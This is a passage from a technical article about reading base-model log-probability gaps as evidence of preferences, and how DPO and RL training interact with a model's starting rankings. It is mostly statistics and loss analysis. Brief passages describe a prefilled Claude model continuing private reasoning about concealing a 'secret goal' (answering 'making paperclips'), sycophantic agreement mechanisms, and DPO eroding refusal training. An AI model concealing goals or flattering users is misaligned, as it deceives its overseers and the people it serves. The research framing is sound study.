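| Two people swap roles (nanny and boy) | 71–82% | 71–74% |
| A person and an object swap roles ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 93–97% | 93–94% |
| The object changes ("The actor won the award" or "the battle") | 91–93% | 91–93% |

Chance is 50%, so the scores contain a lot of information about plausibility, and tuning changed them little. The largest change was Mistral's fall from 82% to 73% on the nanny sentences. This sensitivity to plausibility is useful for testing world knowledge but a problem for testing values, because an answer can get a high probability just by describing something likely.

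Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of plausibility. Kauf and colleagues note that common words raise a sentence's log-probability whatever it describes. People also tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows, so the most common events are not always the ones written about most. Both sentences in each nanny pair use the same words, which controls for word frequency, and this control is worth copying in tests of preferences.

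A tester can change the prompt to check whether the model distinguishes common behavior from approved behavior. The wallet candidates could follow "Most people who find a wallet" in one prompt and "A person who finds a wallet should" in another, with the grammar adjusted. If "keep it" leads by 2 nats in both, the score probably reflects the phrase or how common the behavior is. If "hand it in" takes the lead after "should", the model distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do. Even then, the gap shows what a writer would probably put after "should", which depends on the writer.

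### Who is speaking

A base model has learned from text by many writers, and the prompt contains clues about which kind of writer is likely to come next. As an idealization, its probability for an answer is an average over possible speakers $s$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s).$$

Suppose a model has to complete "Eating meat is" with either "wrong" or "fine". It gives "wrong" a probability of 90% if the speaker is an animal rights campaigner and 10% if the speaker is a chef. If the prompt makes a campaigner 30% likely and a chef 70% likely, "wrong" gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If the same words appear under the heading of an animal charity's website, and a campaigner becomes 80% likely, "wrong" gets 74%. The log-probability gap moves from about 0.7 nats in favor of "fine" to about 1.0 in favor of "wrong", although neither the model nor the two speakers' opinions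 have changed.

Naming the speaker removes much of this ambiguity, but the gap then measures what the model predicts that speaker would say. After "The campaigner said that eating meat is", even a very large gap may give no evidence of how the model would complete the sentence for anyone other than a campaigner.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this into an account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, somewhat as an author does, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to talk about the values of a character in a story the model writes, but more doubtful to attribute values to the model itself.

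Marks and colleagues give an example of how a prompt can supply the character. They started a response for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic chat model, with a line of private reasoning about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. They think it very unlikely that training had encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI. The opening already gave the speaker a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one. Unfinished sentences in preference tests can do the same, as when "My favorite animal is the" presupposes a speaker who has a favorite.

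Experimental evidence also suggests that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had chat models choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They repeated this after prompting the models to act as other characters. The scores for an "evil" character had a correlation of −0.146 with those for the default assistant, so the assistant's scores account for only about 2% of the variation in the evil character's. Base models, unlike chat models, have not been trained to settle on a default character, so leaving the speaker unnamed probably creates even more uncertainty when testing them.

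The most useful speaker for predicting the results of training is usually the one that the training will shape. If developers plan to train an assistant, the tester should score the answers as an assistant's replies in a dialogue, then repeat the test with other speakers to see how much the result depends on the choice of speaker.

### Answers the model scores but doesn't write

Even with the right speaker, a score covers only the answers the tester chose. Suppose the next token is "Yes" with a probability of 0.0002 and "No" with 0.00005. "Yes" leads by about 1.4 nats. If the tester rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, as survey studies commonly do, "Yes" gets 80%. But the model would begin its answer with either word only about once in 4,000 attempts. The other 3,999 might start with "It depends" or another question. If the tester also reports the candidates' total probability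 before rescaling, readers can see how rarely the model would give either answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that chat models often gave the highest first-token probability to one option letter but chose a different option in their written answers. This happened partly because a chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. Telling the model to start with an option letter, or giving it a template to follow, did not remove the mismatch.

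*Look at the Text* (2024) shows how much this can matter on MMLU, a set of four-option knowledge questions on which guessing scores 25%:

| Chat model | Score from the written answer | Score from the first token | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 50.8% | 30.2% | 20.6 |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 43.1% | 34.9% | 8.2 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |

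Gemma did barely better than guessing when judged by its first token, but its written answers were right about half the time. The two methods agreed for Mistral.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two reasons why first-token probabilities may not show which option a model would choose. The model may put most of its probability on tokens that aren't option letters, as when it starts with "I believe the answer is A". Or the first token may look like an option letter but have another meaning, as in "A possible answer could be C". The proposed remedy is to write the opening words of the answer for the model, so that an option letter is the natural next token. Ending a base model's prompt with "Answer:" serves the same purpose. Prefilling makes the letters easier to compare, but it measures what the model would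 do after an opening it might not have written itself.

Despite these results, measuring a base model's probabilities is usually better than asking the model directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on knowledge of language. To test grammar, for example, a tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. Five of the six models had already been trained on instructions, and none of the tasks concerned values, so the study supports a general caution about prompting more than a specific claim about base models' preferences.

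Kauf and colleagues' results for Mistral on the nanny sentences fill part of that gap:

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sentences' log-probabilities | 82% | 73% |
| Ask which of the two sentences is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
| Ask whether each sentence is plausible, yes or no (chance is 25%) | 14% | 46% |

A tester who asked the model which sentence was more plausible would conclude that instruction tuning had improved its knowledge by 21 percentage points, while one who read the log-probabilities would conclude that tuning had reduced it by 9. Tuning probably taught the model to answer questions, which helped when it was asked directly but not when its log-probabilities were read. Someone who tests preferences by asking a base model and its tuned version the same question can likewise mistake a new ability to answer for a new opinion.

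*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) avoided this error. It used base and tuned models as judges to score texts against written criteria. In its 12-billion-parameter pair, the base model failed a basic validity test on all three tasks while the tuned model passed, so the paper did not treat any difference between them as a change in preferences caused by training.

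A model can rank the right answer first while giving odds far from what the evidence supports, so checking that its top answer is sensible isn't enough to validate the size of a gap. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, gave models puzzles generated by short hidden programs. For each puzzle, they could calculate exact probabilities for the possible answers, given an assumption about which programs are likely. Models got up to 92% of the answers right. Yet in 45 of the 46 cases where the models' probabilities were available, they were further from the exact values than those of a baseline that treats every keystroke as equally likely. The prompts didn't state the assumption about programs, so some of the distance may come from models making a different one.

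### Does a base model have preferences at all?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the most direct argument that a higher probability doesn't show a preference, although their subject is reasoning, not values. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting plausible text, whether or not the text is correct. They point out that a good textbook may deliberately print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that continues "Answer:" with "C. The answer is incorrect because..." has predicted such a textbook well, so its "C" shouldn't be scored as an attempt at the right answer. They found passages of this kind in a pretraining dataset, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand.

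They compare the practice to taking a program trained to classify tumors and testing how well it guesses patients' gender. The program may guess less accurately for older patients, but that wouldn't show that a program trained to identify gender would have the same bias. They argue that researchers likewise can't assume that findings about base models apply to models trained to follow instructions.

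Gilg and colleagues say that language models have preferences in the weaker sense that they reliably pick some options over others. Preference in this sense requires consistency but not feelings, beliefs or approval, and a base model can have it.

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found a leaning of this kind toward Python in models that write computer code. The study first measured it just after a tag in the prompt that named a language, so the models might simply have been following the tag. On ten prompts with no tag, the models still leaned toward Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and competing language, and the three exceptions all involved PHP. Instruction tuning did not remove the pattern. The difference between prompts tagged for Python and prompts tagged for another language was larger in the tuned model in all 15 combinations, by 12% on average.

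A tendency to agree with the user also starts before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) inserted a wrong answer into the prompt and traced which parts of Llama-3.1-8B carried it through to the model's answer. The same mechanism was present in the base model. The ten parts with the strongest effect in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model, so post-training amplified the tendency.

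Both findings suggest that base-model results can carry over after fine-tuning, but neither shows that a base model values anything. The model may default to Python simply because Python is common in its training data. The two sides mostly disagree about what the word "preference" implies. To predict what training will do, a tester needs only the weaker sense, a leaning that persists when the order, wording and format change. A log-probability gap is not enough evidence for claims about what a model believes or wants.

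Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has goals of its own. The views they describe range from the model being like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals itself to it being like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. They note that researchers typically see base models the first way. If that is right, a preference measured before fine-tuning belongs to whichever character the prompt brings out.

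### Checks before using a result

A log-probability gap should pass these checks before anyone uses it to predict the effects of training:

1. **Order:** If the prompt lists options, the same answer leads when the tester reverses them.
2. **Format:** The model gets easy factual questions right in the same format.
3. **Wording:** The same answer leads across paraphrases of the prompt and of the candidates, and the tester has compared "most people do" with "people should".
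4. **Speaker:** The prompt names the speaker whose behavior training will shape, and the tester reports how the gap changes with other speakers.
5. **Total probability:** The tester reports how much probability the candidates have together before rescaling.
6. **Written answers:** In a sample of at least 100 free continuations, the answer with the higher score also appears more often. If neither answer appears, the gap may still be useful for SFT or DPO on those exact texts, but it is a poor guide to RL.

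## How direct preference optimization treats a wrong starting ranking

Of the main training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most closely linked to the starting model's log-probability gap between two answers, because that gap appears in its loss. The starting model ranks many of the training pairs wrongly, giving the worse answer the higher probability. A formula gives the gap that ideal training would produce, but real training usually stops far short of it, and most of the wrong rankings remain.

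The relevant log-probability gap is the reference model's. That model has usually had SFT already, so measuring the raw base model gives only an estimate of that gap.

### The old gap plus a reward

DPO grew out of a form of RL with a KL penalty. A reward $r(x, y)$ scores each answer, and training maximizes the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the trained model writes. Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. For one prompt, the average reward is $R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, and training maximizes

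$$J(\pi) = R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best $\pi$, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Rewriting $J$ in terms of this distribution gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

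Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result.

Now take a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and let $g$ be the log-probability of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$. Subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's removes $Z(x)$:

$$g^* = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

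The ideal log-probability gap between two responses is the starting gap plus their reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 moves the gap by 10 nats, regardless of where it started.

Raters usually compare answers instead of giving them rewards. DPO therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that the share of raters who prefer $y_w$, called α, depends only on the reward difference. Under that model, the reward difference equals $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use this to write the ideal result in terms of agreement among raters:

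$$g^* = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The added term is also the largest contrary gap that ideal training can overturn:

| Raters who prefer the better answer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 nats | 4.1 nats | 0.4 nats |
| 75% | 110 nats | 11 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 90% | 220 nats | 22 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 99% | 460 nats | 46 nats | 4.6 nats |

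Suppose a model initially favors the worse of two answers by 10 nats, and β is 0.1. If 90% of raters prefer the better answer, ideal training leaves the model favoring it by about 12 nats. If only 60% do, the model still favors the worse answer by about 6 nats even after ideal training. At 50%, training doesn't change the 10-nat gap.

If every possible rater agreed, the added term would be infinite. Most datasets record only one rater's choice per pair, which doesn't show that all raters would agree, but a training run that treats each label as certain has no finite target for the gap. In practice, the developer sets the final gap by choosing when to stop training.

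The formula also assumes that one scale of rewards can explain all the raters' choices. If 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires about 78% to prefer A to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when real preferences break this rule, a larger model can't remove the resulting error. In an extreme case, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so ideal DPO would leave every starting gap unchanged.

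### What it takes to flip a pair

DPO skips the reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward difference, which comes to $\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})$, where $g_\theta$ is the current gap. It then trains the model so that this difference predicts the raters' choices. For each pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

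Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so at first $g_\theta = g_{\text{ref}}$ and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. After that, the loss depends only on how far the gap has moved from $g_{\text{ref}}$.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem follows from this. Suppose the reference model favors the worse answer by $c$ nats, so that $g_{\text{ref}} = -c$. The ranking flips when $g_\theta$ reaches zero, which means the gap has moved by $c$. Putting those values into the loss shows that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

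$$L \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

With β = 0.1, the required loss falls quickly as the starting error grows:

| Starting error, $c$ | Loss needed to flip the pair | Strength of the push at that point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 95% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.3% |

The last column shows how large the loss gradient on the gap still is when the ranking is about to flip. Its size is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}))$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the gap moves in the right direction. For a pair that starts 50 nats wrong, almost no gradient is left by the time the gap reaches zero.

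*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction." In its example, β is 1, the starting gap is −3 and the current gap is −1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but the push has already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12.

The DPO loss measures how far a pair has moved from the reference model, so a falling average loss doesn't show that rankings are improving. Suppose training moves two pairs 5 nats each toward the better answer. At β = 0.1, the loss on each pair drops from 0.693 to 0.474. If the reference model favored the worse answer by 3 nats in the first pair and 10 in the second, only the first pair is now ranked correctly. Wills and colleagues likewise say that DPO optimizes whether the better answer has gained on the worse one since the reference model.

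With a smaller β, a wrongly ranked pair flips at a higher loss, which looks easier to reach. A pair that starts 50 nats wrong flips at a loss of 0.474 when β = 0.01, compared with 0.007 when β = 0.1. The gap still has to move 50 nats, but the gradient shrinks more slowly as it moves.

For identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, the starting gap does set a firm limit. IPO trains every gap to move by a fixed amount, $1/(2\tau)$, where τ is a setting like β. With τ = 0.1, that amount is 5 nats. Chen and colleagues show that if a model starts out favoring the wrong response by more than this amount, it must still rank the pair wrongly when it fits the IPO loss perfectly.

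### Few pairs flip in practice

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 open models, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the better answer the higher probability. On the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of assistant replies that crowdworkers compared in pairs, all 14 scored between 45.5% and 46.7% using summed log-probability, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 46.0%, and the much larger Gemma-7B scored 46.5%.

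Scores that similar suggest that something other than ability decides most of the rankings. The most likely cause is length, because raters often prefer the longer answer and summing log-probabilities penalizes it. On a synthetic dataset, 13 of the 14 models scored between 81% and 95% when answers were ranked by mean log-probability per token, so most models can rank some kinds of pairs well before any preference training.

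Chen and colleagues next compared the models with the ideal ranking accuracy. They estimated α from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human ratings per pair. Because they didn't know every model's β, they computed the ideal accuracy for five values of β between 0.01 and 10.

| Tuned model | Measured ranking accuracy | Lowest ideal | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
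| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |

By per-token mean the four models scored 53% or 54%, still far below the median ideals of 73% to 98%.

The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the calculation assumed that only about one person in a thousand would disagree. At β = 0.1, that is enough to overturn a gap of 69 nats, but four matching votes are weak evidence for such strong agreement. The ideal also assumes perfect training on these pairs, which the models may never have seen, so part of the shortfall may come from learning on one dataset and testing on another.

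Comparing models before and after DPO avoids both problems. On the same pairs, DPO hardly changed the share of correct rankings. Zephyr went from 41.5% after SFT to 42.1% after DPO, and Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked whether the models ranked 1,000 training pairs correctly before training and at each later stage. In the Pythia run they report in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started wrong had been corrected when the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point. The average loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because the margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Most of the pairs it ranked correctly at that point were ones it had ranked correctly at the start.

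The model flipped many more pairs, but only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, which is a standard sign of overfitting.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether better rankings led to better writing. They sampled 500 answers from the Pythia model at different stages of training and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. Early in training, the win rate (the share of comparisons won) rose with ranking accuracy. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

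In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together only when the factor was 1.25 or more, which kept the model closer to where it started. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages writing ability the model learned in pretraining. The reference term makes wrong rankings hard to flip, but it may also protect the quality of the answers.

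### Does the starting ranking settle the result?

These results are strong evidence that, with the usual amount of DPO, a pair's starting ranking predicts its final one. The theorem gives the distance a gap has to move, expressed as a loss. It would hold equally well for a model that flipped every pair, so it doesn't show that DPO can't change what a model prefers. The Pythia run stopped with fewer than 10% flipped because of a rule about validation loss, and further training flipped more pairs.

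Many of the largest gaps also have little to do with quality. Chen and colleagues list the HH-RLHF pairs that were hardest to learn. In the hardest pair, a user thanks the assistant for advice about private network services. The better answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the worse one is "You're welcome." The reference model assigned "You're welcome." a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. A 180-token paragraph that averages 2.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −450, however good its advice is.

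A model could behave as the raters wanted without ranking this pair correctly. Suppose it gave further advice 99% of the time and wrote "You're welcome." 1% of the time. It could word the advice in so many ways that each exact paragraph would be far less probable than the two-word reply, so ranking accuracy would count the pair as wrong. To reverse the ranking, the model would have to give one particular paragraph a probability above 1%, which would mean memorizing it.

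Even ideal training would flip that pair only if raters preferred the paragraph almost unanimously. About 99% would have to prefer it at β = 0.01, and fewer than one in a billion billion could disagree at β = 0.1. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the pair's average loss rose from 0.693 to 3.05, so the gap widened in the wrong direction in at least one run.

DPO can also improve what a model writes while leaving most rankings alone. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. DPO raised the win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 8.4% after SFT to 15.1%, and that of a Llama-3-8B model from 6.2% to 18.2%. Zephyr, also a Mistral-7B model, gained less than one percentage point of ranking accuracy from DPO. The win rate depends on the answers a model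 samples, which almost never match either text of a training pair word for word.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. A model can improve its ranking of two answers in the dataset while moving more probability to a bad answer that isn't in it. They therefore advise measuring the win rate directly to decide when to stop training.

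Zhang and Ranganath also tested whether the KL penalty limits DPO. By the formula, a smaller β, which means a lighter penalty, should allow more change and a higher win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B with values of β from 1 down to 0.001 and compared the win rates with those predicted for ideal training. DPO came close to the prediction when the penalty was heavy and fell well short when it was light. With a light penalty, training difficulties limited the result more than the starting gap did.

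Pairs share the same model, so a change that helps one can hurt another. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The toy model has one adjustable number, so it can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO gave the first answer a probability of 47% and the second, which has the highest reward, only 21%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the second answer got 48%, so which answer came first depended on how often each pair was compared.

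For ordinary DPO runs, this evidence supports the opening section's claim that the base model's ranking predicts the ranking after training. It partly supports the claim that the starting gap predicts how much training a reversal takes, since a larger gap has further to move but some gaps move more easily than others. It doesn't support the claim that the starting ranking limits what training can change, except for methods such as IPO that fix the size of the change in advance.

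### Why both answers can become less probable

DPO can widen the gap between the better and worse answers while both lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the better answer's probability "likelihood displacement." The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than the two in the pair.

The effect appeared in an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and training taught it to prefer one word over another. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training it to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In Llama-3-8B, training it to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and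 "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained.

A model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, and has another vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's raw score is the product of its vector and the prompt's, which is higher the better the two line up. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the prompt's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The two words have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains may line up better with "Yes" than with "No", in which case the shift raises the score of "Yes" more.

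An invented example with two-number vectors shows the arithmetic. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and training shifts the prompt's vector by half of that:

| Word | Vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 85% | 68% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −1.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +1.5 | 5% | 29% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 1 nat, which is what DPO is designed to do. But "No" becomes less probable, and "Yes" becomes almost six times as probable.

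For longer answers, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score called CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the better answer, and $H^-$ the same for the worse answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is large when the two sums point the same way. They divided a dataset into groups by this score and trained a model on each. The higher the score, the more probability the better answers lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, the better answers gained.

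The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. A tester who looked only at the gap between two refusals would have missed the problem, because that gap was changing as intended.

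*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second cause, the "squeezing effect." When training pushes down one token's probability, the raw scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to the probability they already have. The most probable token therefore gains the most, and once the scores are converted to probabilities, most of the others become less probable.

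Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The second and third tokens lose more than half their probability even though training didn't target them, and the most likely token gains. In DPO, the push up on the better answer offsets this effect while the two answers share the same opening, but not after their wording diverges.

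Squeezing is strongest when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs and the answer being pushed down is already unlikely. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities doesn't show whether either condition holds, so testers should record both log-probabilities as well as the difference. They should also check which output the model currently gives the highest probability, since that output may gain the most.

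In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen2.5 model, then trained it to prefer five correct answers over five incorrect ones. They deliberately left the model's most probable answer out of both sets. Training raised the probability of the five correct answers and lowered that of the five incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

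### Changing the loss, the samples or the pairs

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a wrong starting ranking from weakening the training signal. The most obvious is to remove the reference model, so that how strongly a pair affects training depends only on the current gap between its two answers' scores. SimPO (2024) does this. It also scores each answer by its mean log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a set margin.

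Yuan and colleagues kept the reference model but ignored it for pairs that it ranks wrongly. Their method, HyPO, replaces $g_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0, g_{\text{ref}})$. The push on a pair that starts wrong then stays at one half or more until the ranking flips. They compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, starting from base models that had been through SFT:

| Method | Use of the reference model | Mistral-7B win rate | Llama-3-8B win rate |
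|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Always | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| SimPO | Never | 27.3% | 30.7% |
| CPO | Never | 13.1% | 22.3% |
| SLiC-HF | Never | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| TR-DPO | Always, but updated during training | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| HyPO | Only for pairs it doesn't rank wrongly | 32.8% | 34.7% |

Removing the reference model does not by itself guarantee better results than DPO, since two of the three methods without one did worse. SimPO's advantage may come from its margin or its treatment of length. HyPO's scores in the table also depend on a better reference model and an extra margin.

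A more controlled comparison used the basic version of HyPO with the same starting model, data and settings as DPO. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs ended at 60.4% with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO, and the Llama-3-8B win rates were 28.8% and 24.3%. The loss therefore affects how many pairs end up ranked correctly, even when the starting gaps are identical. But about 40% of pairs were still wrong with HyPO, so the fading push explains only part of the problem. The comparison used β = 0.01. At that value, DPO's push on a pair that starts 50 nats wrong fades by only about a quarter before the ranking flips.

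A better reference model helps only so much. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the wrong way. Updating the reference model during training, as TR-DPO does, works differently. Each update resets the loss to 0.693 and restores the full push. If a pair moves 20 nats between updates, one that starts 50 nats wrong flips in the third round. In the ideal case, $k$ rounds add

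$$\frac{k}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

to the starting gap, the same as one round with β divided by $k$. With enough rounds, no finite starting gap is too large, but the penalty no longer keeps the model close to where it began.

Another approach is to train on fresh samples from the model instead of answers that people or other models wrote. Ren and Sutherland explain that this often works better because the model already assigns its own samples fairly high probability, so lowering the probability of one causes less squeezing. But refusal rates collapsed in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which also used the model's own samples. Fresh samples avoid very unlikely answers, but they can produce pairs that are too similar. Zhang and Ranganath add that samples from the starting model become outdated as training changes it.

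Developers can also choose which pairs to train on. Gao and colleagues measured how hard each pair is to learn. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this with new splits, training six models in total, and averaged the losses for each pair. The order in which models learned the pairs was similar across training runs and across models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so difficulty is at least partly a property of the pair.

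Gao and colleagues trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, which raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. These gains may be overstated, because the baseline DPO scores came from earlier work, and Yuan and colleagues' own DPO run on Llama-3-8B reached 24.3%. Gao and colleagues' direct comparisons are stronger evidence, since four models trained on two datasets all did better without the hardest pairs.

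Difficulty in this sense is separate from whether the starting ranking is wrong. The trial loss measures how far a pair's gap moves when the model trains on other pairs. A pair can start with the right ranking and still be difficult, or start far wrong and move easily. The starting gap shows how far a pair must move to flip, while the trial loss is closer to a measure of how easily it moves. A forecast of which pairs will flip needs both. Gao and colleagues did not test selection by starting gap alone.

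The distinction also helps reconcile two methods that seem to conflict. HyPO strengthens training on pairs with a wrong starting ranking, while Gao and colleagues drop pairs that are hard to learn. Both methods raised win rates, and they may act on different pairs.

A third possibility is that the label is wrong and the model is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could then amplify the error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping full weight on pairs where the model agrees with the label and correcting only those where it disagrees. In simulations with randomly reversed labels, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.381 with this method and 0.632 with DPO. Gao and colleagues found less evidence of bad labels in real data, where reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not remove the harm those pairs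 did to training.

They think instead that the hardest pairs are beyond what a model of a given size can learn. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Measuring difficulty this way takes six trial runs, whereas measuring a starting gap takes one pass over each answer. A smaller model can do the trials with less compute. When a 3-billion-parameter model's trials set the order of the data for a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger model still benefited, though slightly less than when it used its own trial results.

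## How reinforcement learning depends on answers the model already samples

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reinforce only answers the model generates itself, so its result depends heavily on how often the starting model produces good ones. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it can train on a pair of answers even if the model would never generate either.

### The chance of sampling a good answer

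Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer is good. The chance that $n$ independent samples are all bad is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one good answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Probability of a good answer, $p$ | Found in 8 samples | Found in 64 samples | Found in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |
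| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

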